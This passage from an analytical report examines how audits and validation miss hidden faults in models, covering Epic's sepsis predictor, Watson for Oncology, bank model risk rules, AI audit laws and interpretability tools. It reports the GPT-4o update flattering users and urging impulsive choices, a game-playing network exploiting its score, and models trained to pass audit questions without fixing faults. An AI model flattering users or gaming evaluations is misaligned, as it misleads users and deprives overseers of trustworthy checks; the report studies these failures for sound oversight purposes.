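In the last row, the model's alerts picked out no more patients with sepsis than a random choice would have, since about 5 per cent of all the patients developed it. These were the patients for whom a warning would have been most useful. As with the chest drains, the score was high because it included many patients whose sepsis doctors had already recognised.

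The model's use of clinicians' suspicions does not explain the whole drop, because less data is also available earlier in a stay. When the first sign of suspicion appeared, the median patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09 between the second and third tests, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. On this comparison, more than half of the Epic model's drop might have happened without any use of orders. The results come from one hospital, and the researchers present reliance on clinicians' behaviour as likely rather than proven.

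Epic disputed the broader conclusion. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an average AUC of 0.65, well below Epic's figures, though results varied greatly between sites.

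Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This is good evidence that the new version does more than repeat what doctors already think. Doctors may have inflated its accuracy by ordering tests and antibiotics in response to its alerts, but sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, which makes a large effect less likely.

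The threshold at which the model caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of its cases. Wong and colleagues found no major unexplained gaps in results by age, sex, race or ethnicity. They suspect that the model does worse when sepsis develops during a hospital stay than when patients arrive with it, but they did not report results for those two groups separately.

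Many organisations kept using the old version for years after its fault was published. According to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 were still using it in August 2025. All four health systems in their study had relied on it for alerts until they switched. One was the University of Michigan, where researchers had exposed the fault. Its data on the new version begin in November 2024, so it seems to have kept the old one for another three years. Hospitals may have good reasons to keep a weak alarm, since replacing it takes work and it may seem better than none.

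### Watson for Oncology

Epic's model could at least be checked against a measurable outcome, whether a patient developed sepsis. Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals as a source of treatment advice, had no such standard. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York taught it what to recommend. According to the STAT investigation, this training reflected the doctors' preferences rather than data on which patients survived. IBM said specialists at the same hospital had validated the system before hospitals used it. If the doctors there shared a mistaken habit, Watson would have learned it and they would have approved the result.

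Most later studies measured concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched that of local doctors. Concordance is attractive because a hospital can measure it in weeks rather than wait years to see who survives. But Watson and the doctors can agree and both be wrong, and when they disagree, the figure does not show which was right. Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* reports 96.4 per cent agreement on lung cancer at an Indian hospital and 49 per cent on stomach cancer in South Korea. IBM attributed the lower figure to differences between Korean guidelines for stomach cancer and Memorial Sloan Kettering's. This is plausible, so the figure may reflect a difference between countries rather than an error by Watson.

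The overall rate also hid large differences between groups. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies. It reports agreement in 81.5 per cent of cases in its main comparison of 1,807 patients, although its counts by stage of disease add up to 84 per cent.

| Cancer | Agreement, stages I to III | Agreement, stage IV |
|---|---|---|
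| Breast | 91% | 82% |
| Colorectal | 91% | 75% |
| Lung | 63% | 91% |
| Stomach | 69% | 42% |

The figures for stomach cancer come from only 107 patients, 43 of them at stage IV. Agreement was also defined generously, since Watson sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and a match with either of the first two counted. When Zhou and colleagues counted only "recommended", agreement across all 2,463 patients fell to 52.7 per cent, and a manager could truthfully report that figure or the higher one.

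In 2018, STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (Fortune, 2018). According to the documents, the errors arose because Watson was trained on hypothetical cases instead of real patients. In one example, described by DOTmed, Watson recommended bevacizumab, which can cause fatal bleeding, for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from testing and did not involve a real patient. IBM called the report inaccurate and out of date, and there was no evidence of harm to patients.

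These documents show that people inside the project knew of bad recommendations, so those faults were hidden mainly from customers. They do not show that Watson relied on a spurious association, because nobody published an analysis of which features of a case led to the bad advice. Watson is stronger evidence of how little one can learn from an agreement rate. By the time of STAT's first investigation, more than 50 hospitals had agreed to use the system, but IBM had published no scientific paper on how it affected doctors or patients.

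### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested its update to GPT-4o more thoroughly, but still released a model that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes why. Before release, the company ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, had experienced staff talk with the model, checked it for safety, and ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users.

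The automatic tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had not asked the testers to look for it, and none of its release checks tested for it. The managers decided to release the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

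The test results and the fault had a common cause. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, much as the reward models in the previous section did. The A/B test used the same kind of ratings as one of its measures, so it partly measured what the training had just increased, and a more flattering model could be expected to do well on it.

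The update is also an example of entanglement. It combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over its testers. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion and said it would in future block a release over such concerns, even if the metrics looked good. This is persuasive with hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about every update, their doubts about this one carried little information. Testers are much harder to overrule when they can name the problem and produce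 ten examples of it.

This fault extended beyond a small subgroup, which is probably why it came to light so quickly. The flattery may have been more dangerous for users seeking deeply personal advice than for those working on a spreadsheet, and OpenAI says it had not paid much attention to people using ChatGPT for such advice.

### Staged release and rollback

Companies can reply that they do not need to find every fault in advance if they can withdraw a bad version quickly. OpenAI's response supports this. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a delay of a few more weeks would have exposed many more of them. Staging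 the release helped less, since the A/B test on a small group of users had not revealed the problem.

Trying a system locally before buying it has a similar effect. A Danish hospital found that Watson for Oncology agreed with its doctors in only about 33 per cent of cases and decided against the system. The low agreement was a sound reason not to rely on Watson there, though it did not prove that Watson was wrong.

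These safeguards depend on somebody noticing the fault. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, a company that first released its system for 1 per cent of requests would see 10,000 a day. Five would be failures in the subgroup, which could be expected to produce one complaint every ten days, so the company would almost certainly proceed to the full release. Rollback also requires an earlier version that works and people ready to switch to it. OpenAI controlled every copy of its model and could replace them all in a day, while Epic's customers each had to make their own decision.

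### Model risk management in banks

Banks have perhaps the most developed internal practice for catching bad models, because they have long used models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses. In the United States, the standard guidance from 2011 was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance site, says that insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms also based their rules on it because it was the most concrete document available.

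Under this approach, a bank keeps an inventory of its models and their uses. People who did not build a model validate it before use. They are supposed to provide "effective challenge", meaning they have the knowledge, independence and authority to question the model and get it changed. After release, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis.

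A hospital that followed these rules would probably have caught the problem with Epic's first model. It would have run the model on its own records before turning on the alerts, as the Michigan researchers did afterwards, and a good validator would have questioned why antibiotic orders were among the inputs. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without validating them first. Even with validation, catching the problem would have depended on the choice of outcome, because a validator who accepted Epic's definition of when sepsis begins might well have reproduced Epic's good results.

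Effective challenge could also have helped with GPT-4o, by giving the uneasy testers a formal right to delay the release until somebody had examined their concern. An inventory helps with undeclared consumers because each department must state which models it uses. An inventory helps less with entanglement inside a model, because a validator who approves each input separately can still miss their combined effect.

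In lending, outcomes analysis cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a credit model wrongly treats people who have recently moved house as bad risks. The bank turns them down, so it never learns that most would have repaid. Its repayment records cover only the applicants the model accepted, and the model may look excellent on those. Comparing subgroups is limited in a bank, as in a hospital, to the properties that somebody thought to record.

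American regulators replaced the guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the documents they withdrew, which include SR 11-7, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The Federal Reserve's replacement, *SR 26-2* (2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate says that the earlier threshold was $1 billion and that the new text defines "model" more narrowly.

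The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker. A bank that adopts a chatbot like GPT-4o must therefore decide for itself how to validate it. For models still covered, RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as saying that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Banks now largely decide how hard their validators look for hidden faults.

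## Would an outside audit find it?

An outside audit can find a hidden failure mode if the auditors can compare a model's answers with what later happened to the people concerned, or examine the model and its training data. New York City's hiring law and Illinois's new AI law require much less. New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people of each sex and race. From 2028, Illinois's audits will check whether developers follow the law and their own safety plans.

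### What auditors examine

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and the methods behind it meet particular criteria. Auditors can check a developer's documents and procedures, test the model's outputs, or examine the model itself and its data. Many audits combine these approaches, but some approaches are more likely than others to reveal an association that nobody suspected. The network that detected pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital illustrates the difference.

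An auditor checking documents and procedures would ask whether the developers kept a held-out test set, who approved the network and whether everyone followed the rules. The developers could pass on every point, because the network really did achieve its high AUC on held-out images. A good auditor might notice if they had never tested the network at a third hospital. That criticism would be useful, but it would not reveal what the network had learned.

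An auditor testing outputs chooses some measures and runs the model on a set of cases. Comparing results by hospital would have exposed the model's reliance on the hospital, but the auditor would have had to think of doing so. Comparisons by age and sex probably would not have exposed it. Output tests can also reveal unexpected problems if someone reads the individual mistakes, which is how Oakden-Rayner discovered the role of chest drains. He needed a radiologist's training, the images and the correct labels to do this.

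An auditor who had the training data could compare the labels with everything recorded about each image. Because most of the pneumonia images came from one hospital, the hospital would be near the top of any list of features that predict the label, even if nobody had suspected it beforehand. The list would also contain many harmless features, and the auditor would still have to test which ones the network used. Features that nobody had recorded would be missing from the list, such as the reversal of light and dark in Mount Sinai's emergency images. An auditor would have to look at the images or inside the model to find those.

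### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

American health systems use commercial software to identify patients likely to become seriously ill, so they can offer those patients extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used program. It scored about 70 million patients a year, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study.

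The researchers reasoned that two patients with the same score should need the same amount of help, whatever their race. They compared the scores with the patients' health, measured by their active chronic conditions. At every score, Black patients were sicker than white patients.

The cause was the choice of label. The program accurately predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated high costs as a sign of serious illness. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so their costs understate how ill they are.

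Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients have the same three chronic conditions. Next year's care will cost $12,000 for one but $7,000 for the other, who struggles to get appointments. If the program predicts both costs perfectly and the health system offers help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $10,000, it will turn away the patient who already gets too little care.

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the program selected for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that without the bias, the figure would have been 46.5 per cent. By that estimate, if the number of places stayed the same, the program passed over about 62 per cent of the Black patients it should have selected.

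An ordinary held-out test could not have revealed this, because its labels would also have been costs. The pneumonia project of the 1990s had the same problem with its labels.

The researchers could find the bias because they had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. The scores alone could have shown at most that the program selected few Black patients, and the vendor could have replied that those patients were less ill. Comparing the scores with the patients' costs would have confirmed that the program worked as designed, so the researchers needed a measure of illness that the program had not been built to predict.

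However, the researchers were looking for racial bias from the start. The study is good evidence that auditors with outcome data can trace a disparity to its cause, but weaker evidence that they would find one affecting a subgroup nobody had thought to check. If the program had also underestimated the needs of patients who live alone, a comparison by race might not have shown it.

### New York City's hiring law

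New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it each year for race and gender bias. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. The requirements took effect in July 2023. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) describe the law as the first attempt to create an auditing regime for commercial machine-learning systems.

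The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool recommends 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, and the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, auditors calculate this ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. According to the same source, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of possible discrimination under the "four-fifths rule".

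The calculation doesn't measure whether the tool chose the right people. Suppose a hospital used the same measure to audit software like the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and the software had selected 100 of 1,000 Black patients and 100 of 1,000 white patients. The impact ratio would be a perfect 1.00. But if 200 of the Black patients and 100 of the white patients needed help, the software would have missed at least half of the Black patients who needed it.

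An impact ratio is also unaffected by any cue that is equally common in every group. Suppose a company's best employees mostly came through a referral scheme that gave applicants a CV template. A hiring tool trained on their applications might learn to favour the template. If 40 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women use it, and the tool recommends 50 per cent of applicants with the template and 10 per cent of those without, it recommends 26 per cent of each sex. The ratio is again 1.00, although the tool is mostly sorting CVs by layout.

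Casper and colleagues make the more general point that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased. The audit's tests also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly all applicants over 55 and still have good ratios. The ratios can be unreliable for the smallest combinations of sex and race, because in a group of ten applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points.

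Auditors have found such problems in practice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits from the law's first years and built software to carry out such audits. They discuss difficulties with the reliability of the data, the choice of groups and the impact ratios themselves. They work for an auditing firm, so they have experience with the law but also stand to gain from broader audits.

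Many employers may never have an audit done. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An outsider cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law or had nothing to publish because they do not use a hiring tool covered by the law.

The city's own inspectors had similar trouble. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*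 (2026).

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. A newsletter from his office, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The city has promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

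### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues sort audits by what access the auditors have. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's parameters and internal activity, and train it further to see how it changes. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as code, training data, details of its use and the developer's own test results. When the researchers wrote, in early 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models had been black-box as far as the public knew, sometimes with limited documentation.

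An outside audit may not find a spurious association. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss the same failures that ordinary test sets miss. A developer who knows the audit questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

Auditors who see only the final output also cannot study a system's parts separately. Many chatbots have a filter that blocks harmful answers. If every answer in the audit is harmless, auditors cannot tell whether the model is safe or the filter is catching its mistakes, so they cannot tell what might happen if the company changed the filter. Asking the model for its reasons does not help much, because language models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

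Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show what white-box access adds. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can collect conversations that show no flattery, but the next one might. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a classifier on the model's internal activity to detect whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't tell, the model probably doesn't have that information to act on.

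If the classifier failed to find the information, that would be strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on it, though the classifier might simply be too weak. Failure also seems unlikely, since a capable chatbot has to keep track of what the user has said. If the classifier succeeded, the auditor would learn only that the information is available to the model, just as Zech and colleagues' hospital classifier showed only that the X-rays contained the cue. Further tests would have to establish whether the model uses the information.

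*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box audits, treating them as the minimum because they give concrete evidence about the particular system under review. They also work on any kind of model, are easy to repeat, show how the system would behave in practice, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access. The two papers disagree less than their arguments might suggest, since neither claims that queries are useless or always sufficient.

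The cases in medicine and image recognition suggest that queries are a good way to test a suspected cue. Pfungst had only black-box access to Clever Hans, and DeGrave and colleagues needed no more to confirm that their COVID-19 detectors responded to markers. But the suspicion usually came from other sources, such as a close look at the data or heatmaps, which commonly require access to the model's internals. Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison relied on patients' health records, so for some faults, access to outcomes may be more useful than access to the parameters.

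Developers have reasons to restrict access. An auditor could leak the model or its training methods, which would help competitors and perhaps people who want to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may also fear what auditors would find, because evidence of poor performance or careless management could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. In 2021, while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, Google lobbied against giving auditors direct access to source code. It argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

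The researchers think developers can manage the risk of leaks. A developer could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors work on site, or sign confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. The researchers note that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's staff. Their case is persuasive on secrecy, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet designed an interface secure and flexible enough for every test. These measures also wouldn't help with a developer who fears the findings.

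A weak audit can do harm by leading customers and regulators to trust a system more than they should. Casper and colleagues therefore want every audit report to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether "no problems found" follows months of work on the model or a few hundred questions.

### Illinois and California

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

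The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe its methods and the information it used, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

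These are sensible protections, but the auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes this as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. The law does not require the auditor to test the model, and the "materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance might not include its parameters or training data. A developer's plan must describe how it uses outside experts to assess catastrophic risks, so somebody else may test the model. The auditor would then check whether the developer had followed the plan.

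The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the faults in the earlier cases. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helped with weapons, committed crimes without supervision or escaped control. A chatbot that gave bad advice to patients with one rare condition could harm hundreds of them, one at a time, without meeting that definition.

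California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors but does not itself require any company to have an audit. From 1 January 2029, anyone who carries out a "covered" audit must join a state register. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own work or negotiate for a job with the company during an audit. An employee who had a major role in the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it.

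The most useful provision for finding hidden faults requires the auditor's report to state what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. Casper and colleagues recommended something similar. A company could still give an auditor very little access, but the report would have to say so. The report goes to the company, and the law does not require publication. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead, provided their reports cover the same subject matter, so they may describe gaps in access differently.

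A companion law, SB 813, comes closer to examining the models themselves by setting up a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI systems and models from January 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, says that these organisations must have suitable expertise and use credible methods, and that working groups will help identify standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when expectations are defined. The same is true of any compliance audit, but those expectations are unlikely to cover a fault that nobody anticipated.

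### Why financial auditing works differently

These laws borrow from financial auditing. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and California has special provisions for accountants. The rules on independence and confidentiality transfer well to AI, but the methods for finding errors do so less well.

A financial auditor can learn a lot from a small sample. Suppose a company reports sales of $100 million, of which $5 million are false. The auditor picks 60 dollars at random from the total and checks the invoice each one belongs to, so larger invoices are more likely to be checked. Each dollar has a 5 per cent chance of being from a false sale. The chance that all 60 miss is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the auditor is very likely to find at least one false sale.

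This works because each sale leaves records, such as a contract, a delivery note and a bank payment. Customers and banks produce some of these, so the auditor does not have to rely on the company alone. Accounting rules also define what a correct entry is. The auditor can therefore recognise a false sale when it appears in the sample, without guessing beforehand which customer or product it would involve.

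An AI model's answers often have no records that an auditor could check them against. When a network correctly labels an X-ray, its output does not show whether it relied on the lungs or on signs of which hospital took the image. If it wrongly clears a patient, the mistake may go unnoticed unless the patient returns. An auditor who samples the network's answers may therefore see the fault without recognising it.

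Rare errors also matter more in an AI audit than in a financial one. False sales of $50,000 are 0.05 per cent of the company's total, and an auditor could reasonably ignore them. If an AI system fails on the same share of requests, all the failures may affect one small group of people, and a random sample of 60 requests would very probably include no failures. A financial auditor can improve the odds of finding false sales by concentrating on large invoices, but nobody can concentrate on a subgroup without knowing that it exists.

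Financial auditors miss things too, especially when managers forge the records, so financial and AI audits differ in degree. Obermeyer and colleagues' study resembled a financial audit more than most AI audits do. Hospitals had recorded patients' illnesses for their own purposes, so the researchers could check the scores against those records. Employers have no such records for applicants a hiring tool rejects, because they never see how those applicants would have done the job.

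## Which tools can find an association nobody suspected?

Heatmaps, automated searches for weak subgroups and auditing tools for language models have all exposed faults their users did not expect, but none does so reliably. In controlled trials, people with heatmaps often failed to reject a faulty model, and people with search tools often blamed the wrong group of inputs. The best tool in a large test on language models identified a planted behaviour in 58 per cent of attempts.

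### Computing a heatmap

Lapuschkin and colleagues, who found the copyright tag on the horse pictures, made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the model's output among the pixels, so if the score for "horse" is 10, the pixels' shares add up to 10.

The method works backwards through the network. It splits each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

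Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i supplied to neuron j, Σₖ zₖⱼ is everything that j received, and Rⱼ is j's share of the score. Suppose the score for "horse" is 10 points, with 8 from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. If the corner with the tag supplied three-quarters of A's input and half of B's, it gets 6 points from A and 1 from B. The rest of the picture gets the other 3 points, so the heatmap is brightest in the corner.

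Many other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. This differs from measuring how much the pixel contributes to the current score, because a pixel can contribute a lot even when a small change to it would make little difference.

The areas a heatmap doesn't highlight can also be informative. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played a computer pinball game better than people do. After long training, its heatmaps no longer highlighted the flippers. The researchers watched the games and found that the network moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled over the switch repeatedly. The software allowed this, but a real pinball machine would stop the game after a few strong shoves.

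### Grouping heatmaps

To save people from looking through heatmaps one at a time, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for each picture of a class, such as horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are to each other and group the similar ones.
4. Look for a large gap in a series of numbers that the grouping produces, called eigenvalues. The gap indicates how many clearly separate groups there are.

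A person then inspects a few groups instead of every heatmap. SpRAy compares heatmaps rather than pictures because two photographs of horses can look quite different even when their heatmaps are bright in the same corner. The older classifier's heatmaps for horses formed four groups, two of which highlighted the tag. One of these two groups came from upright pictures and the other from wide ones, presumably because shrinking the pictures put the tag in different places.

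Separate groups can be harmless. Lapuschkin and colleagues' neural network recognised some ships by their sails and others by the wheelhouse, and both are reasonable cues. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) added a score for how cleanly the heatmaps of a class separate, so that reviewers can start with the most suspicious classes. They still have to decide whether a group reflects a legitimate feature, such as sails, or a spurious one, such as a copyright tag.

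SpRAy works best when a cue stays in one place and appears in many pictures. A cue that covers the whole image, such as its brightness, would not produce a shared bright spot. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy on small data sets with very strong spurious associations and found that it struggled with complex features and with groups of very uneven size. The second weakness is serious because models that rely on a spurious cue usually fail on the smallest groups. The researchers knew of no widely suitable alternative except labelling the pictures by hand.

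### Heatmaps for people who suspect nothing

The horse tag example suggests that heatmaps can expose an unknown cue, but it is a single success by specialists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models with faults they had deliberately introduced. The models estimated age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or identified dog breeds.

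For each faulty model, the researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then checked that the model depended on this cue by adding it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of these pictures to the class trained with the cue. They counted a model as sound if it switched fewer than 10 per cent, whichever cue and class they tested.

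They first tested whether a heatmap would confirm a cue that the user already suspected. For each picture with a tag, they compared the heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across four gradient-based methods.

| Model | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
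|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (relies on the tag) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound (ignores the tag) | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag for both the faulty and the sound models. For dogs, the simplest method scored 0.71 with the faulty model and 0.76 with the sound one. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues had better evidence, because they also cut the tag out of some pictures and pasted it into others.

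The researchers then tested the case where none of the available pictures contains the tag. They compared the faulty models' heatmaps with those of sound models, reasoning that a user would have no cause for concern if the two looked alike. Three of the four methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 for similarity, and the fourth between 0.64 and 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. By their own scale, however, the three lower scores indicate only weak similarity, so the heatmaps did differ. A user would probably still learn little from them, because the pictures contained no tag to highlight and a user seldom has a sound model for comparison. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

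Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible spurious cues. One group saw heatmaps, another saw the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, and a third saw results from TCAV, a concept test that measures how much an answer depends on a user-defined feature, such as stripes. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

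| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had the concept test and knew about possible cues gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint of the scale. The test's drawback for finding unknown cues is that somebody must think of a feature before testing it.

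The explanations did have some effect on people who had not been told. With heatmaps or the concept test, their median rating of the faulty model was 3 rather than 4, while their rating of the sound model stayed at 4. Showing them the influential training pictures lowered both ratings, so the pictures may only have made people more cautious. A rating of 3 would be unlikely to stop a release, but it might prompt someone to investigate.

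These results do not contradict the discovery of the horse tag. Adebayo and colleagues did not test layer-wise relevance propagation or the grouping of heatmaps. The tag was also on many of the horse pictures, so anyone who looked through enough heatmaps would come across it. But we can't tell from a published discovery how many other people looked at heatmaps and missed a cue.

### Searching for weak subgroups

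A search tool looks for something that a model's errors have in common, rather than explaining individual answers. It needs test cases with correct labels, but it doesn't need subgroup labels beforehand, so it is a possible remedy for hidden stratification.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, start by running a model on held-out pictures and recording which ones it gets wrong. They then use CLIP, the general model trained on pictures and text, to turn each picture into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. For each class, they train a linear classifier to predict from the embedding x whether the original model was right:

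d(x) = w · x + b

The classifier's weights, w, define a direction in the embedding space. Pictures with a high d resemble those the model got right, and pictures with a low d resemble those it got wrong. The classifier is too simple to memorise unrelated errors, so it can predict errors on new pictures only if they follow a fairly simple pattern. Its accuracy on pictures it wasn't trained on therefore indicates how strong the pattern is.

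The last step is to describe the pattern in words. CLIP can place captions in the same space as pictures, so the researchers compare a specific caption, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass", with a general one, such as "a photo of a cat". If c and r are the embeddings of the two captions, the score is

w · (c − r) / |c − r|

Subtracting r removes what all the cat captions share, and dividing by the length of the difference puts the captions on the same scale. The lowest-scoring caption best describes the errors.

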